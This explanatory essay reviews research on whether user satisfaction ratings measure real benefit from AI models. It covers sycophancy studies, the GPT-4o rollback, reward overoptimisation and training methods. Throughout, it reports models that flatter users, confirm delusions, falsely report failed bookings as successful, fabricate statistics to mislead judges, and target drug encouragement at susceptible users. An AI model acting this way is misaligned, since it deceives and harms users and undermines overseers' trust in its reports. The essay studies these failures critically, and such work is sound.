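The experiments had no neutral group because readers often took neutral replies as endorsement, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The experiments also recorded only people's intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later made up with anyone.

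Another problem with the live chats is that the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same name that they deliberately asked for ambiguous situations. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, so it isn't obviously a bad result if they became less willing to make amends.

### Ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

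They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, talk her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that she might send even though it doesn't say what she thinks.

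Chat records rarely show a user's deeper values or what the user did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual harm. A doctor has this potential too, since she controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but whether it causes harm depends on how she acts.

A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The user ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, collected over about a year, that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

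| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, share of ordinary conversations | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

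Assistants most often distorted users' beliefs by confirming what they already thought. In severe cases, they agreed with users who believed they were prophets or were being followed by strangers. Assistants most often distorted users' actions by writing complete messages for them to send, often to partners or relatives, much as in the quarrel between brother and sister. Users usually asked for the confirmation or the messages, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?".

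Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which is too rare to show up in an average satisfaction score. Even if all those users had pressed thumbs-down instead of thumbs-up, the overall thumbs-up rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development. A company worried about this kind of harm should look at ratings for personal topics separately, though in this case even those ratings would not have indicated a problem.

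Many users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated these conversations highly (see the last column of the table). They had cancelled subscriptions, sent angry messages and ended relationships, and most went on believing what the assistant had confirmed. Anthropic therefore oversimplifies when it writes, in its summary of the study, that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. The users who gave low ratings had typically sent a message the assistant wrote, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me".

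So regret seems to separate the two groups better than action does. The researchers often relied on expressions of regret to identify distorted actions and value judgements, and they give this as the reason for the low ratings. Users who have just told an assistant they regret listening to it are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result doesn't show that users generally change their minds once they see the consequences, and someone who regretted a message but never reopened the chat wouldn't appear in the figures.

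Ratings of sessions that distort a user's beliefs don't depend on regret in this way, and they are more worrying. A person who adopts a false belief in a conversation will judge the conversation by that belief. If the assistant has persuaded a woman that her neighbours are spying on her, she will probably remember the conversation as the one in which she finally learned the truth. Asking her to rate it again in a week won't help unless something has changed her mind.

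The above-average ratings also have limits as evidence. People chose whether to give a rating, and probably did so more often after very good or very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who hand their decisions to an assistant may already be fond of it and would have pressed thumbs-up whatever it said. The pattern did hold within each topic, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

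The grading is imperfect too. Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the ratings analysis depends on telling mild from moderate, which are only one level apart. The distorted beliefs were also most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Neither Claude nor the researchers could know whether a user's partner, for example, really was manipulative. They could tell only that the assistant had sounded much more certain than it should have after hearing one side of the story.

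The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. As models improve, fewer people press thumbs-down over simple mistakes, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common.

### Would a preference model choose these replies?

Developers rarely train an assistant on thumbs-up ratings alone. They more often use a preference model trained on people's choices between replies, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would favour distorting replies.

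They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies from a model, for instance by asking it to confirm a dubious claim or tell the user what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, drawing N of the replies and keeping the one that the preference model scored highest. A larger N selects more strongly for replies that the preference model scores highly.

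Suppose half of the replies to a prompt are distorting and a selector picks one from a sample of N = 4. If it picks a distorting reply only when all four are distorting, it does so about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If it picks a distorting reply whenever there is one, it does so about 94% of the time. If its choice doesn't depend on distortion, the rate is 50% for any N.

Selecting replies with the real preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, had much the same effect as using the indifferent selector. The rate of distorting replies didn't change much. This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but selecting replies this way wouldn't remove the problem.

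The test was fairly rough. Its prompts were artificial, and a flat average could hide a preference for distorting replies on some prompts and against them on others. The language model that graded the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes passed one reply and failed another that gave the same advice, because only the first added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant could learn to add that phrase without giving the user any more say in the decision.

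### Liking, wanting and well-being

Conversation records can't show whether people end up better off. To find out, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later.

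Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said at the follow-up that they had acted on the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Even among people with very severe problems, the figure was 62%. Yet two to three weeks after the chat, the well-being of those who had discussed a problem was no better than the hobby group's. It had been slightly lower right after the chat, but this doesn't mean the advice made them feel worse, since talking about a hobby had temporarily cheered up the other group.

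At the follow-up, the researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. On a five-point scale, those who had followed it scored about one point higher than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so the advice may not have caused it. People who act on advice may have been about to feel better anyway, or they may like to think their effort was worthwhile. A company that surveyed only people who had asked for help with a problem wouldn't see this comparison, and might take the gap as proof that its advice works.

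A rating collected later still needs a comparison group. The trial had no group that didn't talk to an AI, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. It also covered only one conversation, with an extra filter to remove harmful advice, and relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to control how strongly the model encouraged a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and claim to have had experiences, while subtracting it made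 the model cold and formal.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to have more. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may want the next cigarette badly and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues measured both, as well as helpfulness and well-being:

| What they measured | Question or scale | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
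|---|---|---|
| Liking | How engaging the model was, 0 to 100 | 7.4 points higher |
| Usefulness | How helpful it was, 0 to 100 | No reliable difference |
| Wanting | Sadness when conversations ended, 0 to 100 | 6.0 points higher |
| Wanting | Intention to seek AI companionship in future, 0 to 100 | 5.8 points higher |
| Well-being | Emotional health, before and after the month | No reliable difference |
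| Well-being | Social health, before and after the month | No reliable difference |

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. The warm models lost about 0.17 points per session, and the cold ones gained about 0.19 as people got used to them. A company that compared the two after one conversation would correctly identify which one its regular users preferred, but would greatly overestimate how much they preferred it.

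People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions of the model. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, which makes it weaker evidence of dependence. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let people spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. But on average, people were no more likely to do so with a warm model than with a cold one.

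Over the month, 23% of people fit the smoker's pattern more closely, wanting the model more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. Moderately warm models scored highest for both liking and attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

A month with a warm model made very little difference to emotional health, with a 95% interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings and personal problems ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

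An entertainment company could reasonably count the warm model as a success, because people enjoyed it and it did no measurable harm on average, but a company that promises to relieve loneliness couldn't. Ratings after each chat mostly measure liking, and return visits come closer to measuring wanting. This trial suggests that both can be high when well-being hasn't improved.

Familiarity can also change how people judge an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI model on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. A comparison between new users of one assistant and regular users of another would therefore be biased.

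### Whose verdict counts

The man who sent the angry message is satisfied. Anyone who reads the conversation and calls it a failure needs a better reason to overrule him than "I would have advised him differently."

He has some strong arguments. He knows his sister, and he knows what he left out of his account because he was tired of repeating it. The reader has only a page of text. Outsiders have already been wrong about users' wishes in simpler cases. For example, testers marked agents as failures for leaving a draft unsent, even though the user had asked them not to send it.

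The outsider's standard is also open to question. Reddit voters are a particular group with their own ideas about families. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they don't aim to define ideal model behavior, since it varies with the person and the culture. Experts may not share the crowd's preferences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness. The experts also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

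People are also entitled to make their own mistakes. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with an adult's choices only to prevent harm to others, not just for the adult's own good. An assistant that insisted on an apology would replace the man's judgement with its own, which Sharma and colleagues count as a form of disempowerment even when the assistant means well. They also say that neither deferring to an assistant nor losing a skill is harmful in itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation can still live by her own values.

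Mill allowed an exception for people who don't know the danger they are in. If a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, you may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. This corrects his mistake about the bridge without overriding his aims. For the same reason, an observer may say that a session failed when the user was wrong about something that mattered to him. If the user's sister had been paying for their mother's care for years without his knowing, he would probably withdraw his five-star rating once he found out.

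This suggests that the user should judge the session after some reflection. That approach is attractive because it keeps the user in charge, replacing his opinion tonight with his own better-informed opinion later. Sharma and colleagues take roughly this view when they judge actions by the person's deeper values and treat regret as a sign that something went wrong.

But a later opinion isn't always a better-informed one. The man may regret a fair message because his sister read it on a terrible day. He may also never regret an unfair one, if the assistant has convinced him that she is selfish and he now reads everything she does in that light. The session has then partly shaped the opinion we would use to judge it. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model similarly changed what people wanted, making them more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. If we ask those people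 whether warm models are good, the models have already influenced their answer.

It is better to ask what the user would think if he knew the facts that bear on his own aims. Philosophers have proposed this as a general account of what is good for a person. Nobody can know all the relevant facts, and an observer who claims to speak for the user's better-informed self may be expressing their own views. The safest way to use the idea is to supply a missing fact and ask the user again. For advice about a quarrel, the missing information is often the other person's point of view, which sycophantic replies were less likely to mention in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A company could ask some users to describe the quarrel as the other person would, show them the assistant's answer to that version, and then ask for a rating. If a user still gives five stars, an observer who disagrees with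 the rating probably disagrees with the user's values.

Even if he gave the session five stars after careful thought and with all the facts, his rating would show only whether it was good for him. The message also affects his sister, who wasn't part of the conversation, never agreed to let his satisfaction stand for hers, and won't be asked to rate the session. Mill's principle protects only choices that don't harm other people, so it doesn't protect this session from criticism.

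The research offers little evidence about people in her position. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing users were to make amends, which matters a great deal to the other person in the quarrel, but they didn't speak to that person. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment entirely by the user's own beliefs and values. A man who fully understands the situation, enjoys hurting his sister and gets help to do it isn't disempowered under that definition. They removed conversations with malicious users for this sort of reason, and they leave harm that users do to others through an AI for future work.

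AI sessions may also affect other people gradually. Akbulut and colleagues found that seeking advice from an AI can change how willing people say they are to ask other people for advice. They also cite research by Ibrahim and others in which people became less satisfied with human company after longer exposure to sycophantic advice. If a man stops calling his friends because the assistant is more agreeable, he may also rate the assistant higher for being agreeable.

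However, a session can succeed even if it upsets someone else. A landlord may be unhappy when a tenant uses an assistant to recover her deposit, and a violent partner may be furious when a woman gets help leaving him. The session fails these people only if it wrongs them, for example by lying about them, exposing their private information or taking something that was theirs. The sister can complain if the assistant invented a history of selfishness from one evening's account, but not just because her brother disagrees with her about their mother's care.

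Harm to others is sometimes easy to detect. If employees use an assistant to write reports, the company can ask the colleagues who have to read them. It can't survey the sister, but it can have someone who hasn't seen the ratings read a sample of the messages its assistant drafts about other people and mark every accusation that the user's account doesn't support.

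## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy users

The company that collected the man's five stars may also use them to train its next assistant. If it does, that assistant will give other users replies like the angry message a little more often. Training is the most demanding use of a satisfaction score, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Keeping the best-rated of 16 replies

The simplest way to optimise for satisfaction is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-rated of several replies. Suppose the rating S has two parts:

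$$S = Y + E$$

Y is the outcome. E is everything else that moves the rating, such as charm, the user's mood or a false claim to have finished. Both average 0 before any selection, and Y has a standard deviation of 1. Assume also that Y and E follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve), jointly as well as separately. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the best-rated reply raises S by 1.77 of its own standard deviations. The outcome changes by

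$$1.77 \times \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,S)}{\operatorname{SD}(S)}$$

If E has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of Y, the covariance is 1 and S has a standard deviation of √2, so the outcome improves by 1.25. Here is the same calculation for two worse ratings:

| Everything else in the rating (E) | Correlation of rating and outcome before selection | Change in rating | Change in outcome |
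|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent of Y | 0.71 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| Standard deviation 3, independent of Y | 0.32 | +5.6 | +0.56 |
| Standard deviation 3, correlation of −0.5 with Y | −0.19 | +4.7 | −0.33 |

When E grows from 1 to 3, the improvement in the rating more than doubles, while the improvement in the outcome falls by more than half. A team that saw only ratings would think the selection had worked better. In the last row, the qualities that please users tend to come with worse work, as when a model reassures users instead of warning them, so selection makes the outcome worse.

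But the rating in the last row already had a negative correlation with the outcome, which a team would probably have found by checking a few hundred sessions. With normal distributions, the average outcome rises or falls in a straight line with the rating, so a rating that is a good sign among ordinary replies is also a good sign among the best-rated ones. Selecting for that rating may then improve outcomes less than expected, but it won't make them worse on average.

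A good proxy fails only if the highest-rated replies differ in kind from the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reply in 100 falsely reports success, and that the others are as in the first row. Each false report gets a rating of 6 and has an outcome of −2. Across all replies, rating and outcome still correlate at 0.56, which most people would consider a strong relationship.

| Replies to choose from | Chance that at least one is a false report | Average rating of the chosen reply | Average outcome |
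|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1 | −0.6 |

As the number of replies to choose from grows, the outcome improves at first because most highly rated replies are better. It gets worse once there are enough replies that one of them is probably a false report. Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it makes well-rated replies more likely and then generates new ones from the altered model, so a kind of reply that was one in 100 at the start can become the usual one.

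### How far optimisation helps

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a rise and fall like this in language models. Asking people about every reply was too expensive, so they used a large preference model instead. They trained smaller preference models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against each smaller preference model and used the large one to check whether the replies had really improved.

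They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is 0 if the new model behaves exactly like the original, and grows as the new model favours replies that the original would rarely have given. For keeping the best of n replies, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score R followed

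$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for selection among n replies, and

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The number α sets the size of the early gain and β sets how quickly the loss catches up. In the formula for selection, the true score peaks when d is α/2β and is back where it began when d is twice that. If 16 replies gave the best result, for example, choosing among about 4,200 would leave the true score no higher than taking the first reply. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

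They also show that normally distributed noise can't produce the decline, for the reason given above. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces replies unlike those the preference model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in all its examples, the preference model may keep favouring length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger preference models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the preference models did little better than guessing.

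Some newer methods train the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate preference model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fit these methods surprisingly well.

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so the exact numbers are out of date. The experiments define the true score as whatever the simulated raters prefer, so they measure only the gap between a preference model and its raters. Gao and colleagues point out that there is also a gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. That second gap matters more for user satisfaction. The airline customer's rating is an example, since a perfect model of her ratings would reproduce her mistake.

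### More approval, no more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether answers from before and after training were right. Readers had three minutes per answer, programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements.

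The questions had known answers, and a full set of tests could check the programs. Training barely improved correctness in any of three set-ups, but people approved of more of the work:

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Replies like those people prefer on a public site for comparing chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
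| Questions | Answers that earlier human judges would accept | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The acceptance rates for wrong work cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain them. Less effort from the judges can't explain them either, because readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

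Wen and colleagues chose their seemingly crude reward for programs because their programmers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward predicted the programmers' approval quite well, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the programmers thought of and were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the reader cited them as the reason for agreeing.

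When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models did become more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The judges rated correctness rather than satisfaction, worked under a time limit, and used models that are small by today's standards. Users who spent hours checking an answer would catch more errors, but many spend less than three minutes.

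### Harm to the few who reward it

A model trained on paid judges' ratings knows nothing about the individual judges, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many people share. Users reveal things about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their ratings can also learn to treat different people differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, in rounds. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version, and a second language model predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The next version learned from the replies with the clearest predicted ratings.

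One of the settings is close to the airline example. The user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to act as though it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users who wanted to steal or take drugs. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

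Not every user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of the users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them to take drugs, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the background no longer described the susceptible users as gullible.

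Such harm is easy to miss in a sample. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this made little difference. They also had another model veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them, which reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead became better at talking users out of the trip, which the vetoing model was less likely to detect.

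The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers had set up to reward bad replies. The results therefore show what training does if some users give feedback like this, but not how many real users do. The 2% figure matters because it means that only a small share of users would have to give such feedback for the results to apply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Soon afterwards, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, a commercial assistant with hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

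OpenAI published two explanations within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as one of the signals OpenAI used to shape its models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

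A modest change in how rewards are weighted can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main reward gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the reward from users' ratings gives them 5 and 8. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores 7.1 and the flattering one 6.6. If they count for 50%, the honest reply scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

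The thumbs-up data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its own explanation an early assessment.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, judged by their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users and release the update. It had used people's approval both to train the model and to check the result, so if flattery raises ratings, both steps will favour it.

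User feedback helped expose the problem after the release, since OpenAI was monitoring that feedback over the weekend when it changed course. Complaints from millions of people who had used the model for a day or two evidently revealed something that ratings in a small trial had not.

### Asking after the consequences

If users' ratings are wrong because they come too early, one remedy is to train on ratings that users give after they learn the outcome. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them can be unethical, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the consequences.

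The main test was an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the assistant can see the products' features. The customer scores −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable $400 television was available scores 0.8.

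The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the simulated customer found out whether the product met the requirement. A language model supplied all the ratings. In the version trained on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' actual results got worse. This version learned, for instance, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

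Two hundred real people then tried assistants trained in these two ways:

| What people reported or got | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning about the product, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

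A company that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have seen little difference between the two assistants. But immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with real results only for the assistant trained on later ratings. So even if a company has shown that satisfaction tracks outcomes for its current model, training the next model on satisfaction can break that link.

The method works because the simulator produces the consequences without seeing what the assistant promised, so the assistant can't improve a later rating by overselling. Even if the simulator is wrong, the assistant gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes, though it may learn to recommend products that the simulator wrongly favours.

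Whether a television has 8K resolution is unusually easy to simulate as a consequence, but nobody has a reliable way to simulate how a sister will take an angry message or what a year of using a tutor does to a student. People in the human study who bought nothing also learned nothing afterwards, so their later ratings couldn't count against an assistant that had wrongly put them off a good product. The booking assistant exploited the same gap in the feedback when the vetoing model stopped it from lying.

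### User feedback as one reward among several

Developers can also make users' immediate reactions only one part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a Llama 3 model that Meta trained on three rewards. Two came from models that had learned from trained annotators' judgements, one scoring helpfulness and the other safety. The third came from a model that predicted whether a user would give a reply a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

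The predictor worked very well before anyone used it to train a model. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. The researchers reasonably concluded that they could use it, alongside other checks, to stop a release that users would like less.

Training on it also achieved its immediate aim. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. But users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000. If the baseline received one heart per 1,000 messages, the aggressive version received about 1.3, which provides little evidence of how users received the other 998 or so messages.

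The replies became more positive and bubbly. When the assistant was trained too hard for hearts, it began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. The heart predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people give a heart to a refusal. Removing these cases from its training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem.

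They judged the moderate version a healthy compromise, and for Meta it may have been. But they measured what was lost with two more preference models, so we don't know whether users got more or less of what they came for. Combining several rewards protects against a fault only if at least one of them penalises it. For example, neither a safety score nor a heart reaction would show that a flight booking had been left unchanged.

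User feedback would be better paired with a check on whether the task got done. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes updating a model on text it receives during use, without human labels. How well this detects failures that look like successes depends on where the text comes from. For example, if a flight booking failed, an error message from the airline's computer would reveal it, but thanks from a customer who didn't know would hide it.

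### Separate tests for sycophancy

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when trials with users looked good. The tests are worthwhile because they give a company some evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval, but they can miss a great deal.

Williams and colleagues ran their harmful models through published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and often found no change from before training. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the models scored no differently from the original, presumably because few test questions resembled those users' messages. Mixing safety examples into the training improved some scores without making the therapy-style conversations any safer. A company would do better to test on conversations like the ones it trained on,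 including some with users who seem unusually dependent or easily led.

A common test of sycophancy counts how often a model changes its answer when the user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how strongly the user's opinion sways the model with how confident the model already was. Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% probability, or odds of 3 to 2, and a user's objection divides the odds by three. The probability drops to 33%, and the model changes its answer. If training raises the initial probability to 90%, the same objection lowers it only to 75%, and the model keeps its answer. The test would show less sycophancy even though the objection had the same influence. According to the paper, training after the initial stage mostly changes how confident models are before the user objects.

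Small tests are also imprecise. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 training runs that each emphasised or suppressed a particular value, and scores the resulting models from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the user). Of the 20 models trained to emphasise a value, 19 scored above a neutral baseline of 2.61, and all 20 trained to suppress one scored below it. The pattern is clear across the whole set, but in 38 of the 40 cases the model's margin of error overlapped the baseline's. A company that had trained only one of these models would therefore often have been unable to tell whether the model had changed.

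Looking inside the model has not solved this either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on programs from the model Wen and colleagues trained, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

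### Limiting how far training can go

Since optimisation helps at first, a developer might do less of it. The usual method is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Meta used one in its experiments with hearts.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the original model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A limit can therefore stop a model near the peak of its true score, but the developer has to know where that peak is. To find it, the developer has to check outcomes at several points during training, because the satisfaction score rises both before and after the peak.

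A limit on average distance also does little to prevent harm to a few people. If training drastically changes a model's replies to 2% of users, by a KL divergence of 5, and leaves everyone else's replies alone, the average divergence is only 0.1. Keeping the best of 16 replies for every user produces an average divergence about 18 times as large.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more specific limit, which keeps training from making the model agree with the user's stance more often but otherwise leaves the model as close as possible to what unrestricted training would have produced. This targets sycophancy directly, but it would also prevent the model from agreeing more often with users who are right, and it wouldn't stop an assistant from falsely claiming to have made a booking.

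Another approach is to update the preference model during training, so that it learns about the new kinds of reply the assistant has begun to produce. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new preference model, adds βd log k to the true score. Gao and colleagues hadn't tested this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a more expert model regularly grades the assistant's latest replies, and the preference model learns from the new grades.

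Retraining a preference model on fresh ratings corrects its mistakes where the graders can recognize them. But if the graders are users who can't see that a booking failed, their new ratings will repeat the old mistake, and the newest preference model will rate false reports of success as good with the most confidence.

### What developers say they aim for

In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that OpenAI cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

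That aim is much closer to success than to approval. But in the same document, OpenAI says it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. It adds that people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. Habit or attachment can also bring people back, so return rates can rise while ChatGPT gets worse at meeting the original aim.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, says that Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and should not flatter them or try to increase their use of it or reliance on it for its own sake. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. This standard is close to judging a session by the user's own better-informed opinion, and it is just as hard to measure. Training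 towards such aims isn't enough either, since the preference model in the selection test described earlier did little to filter out distorting replies.

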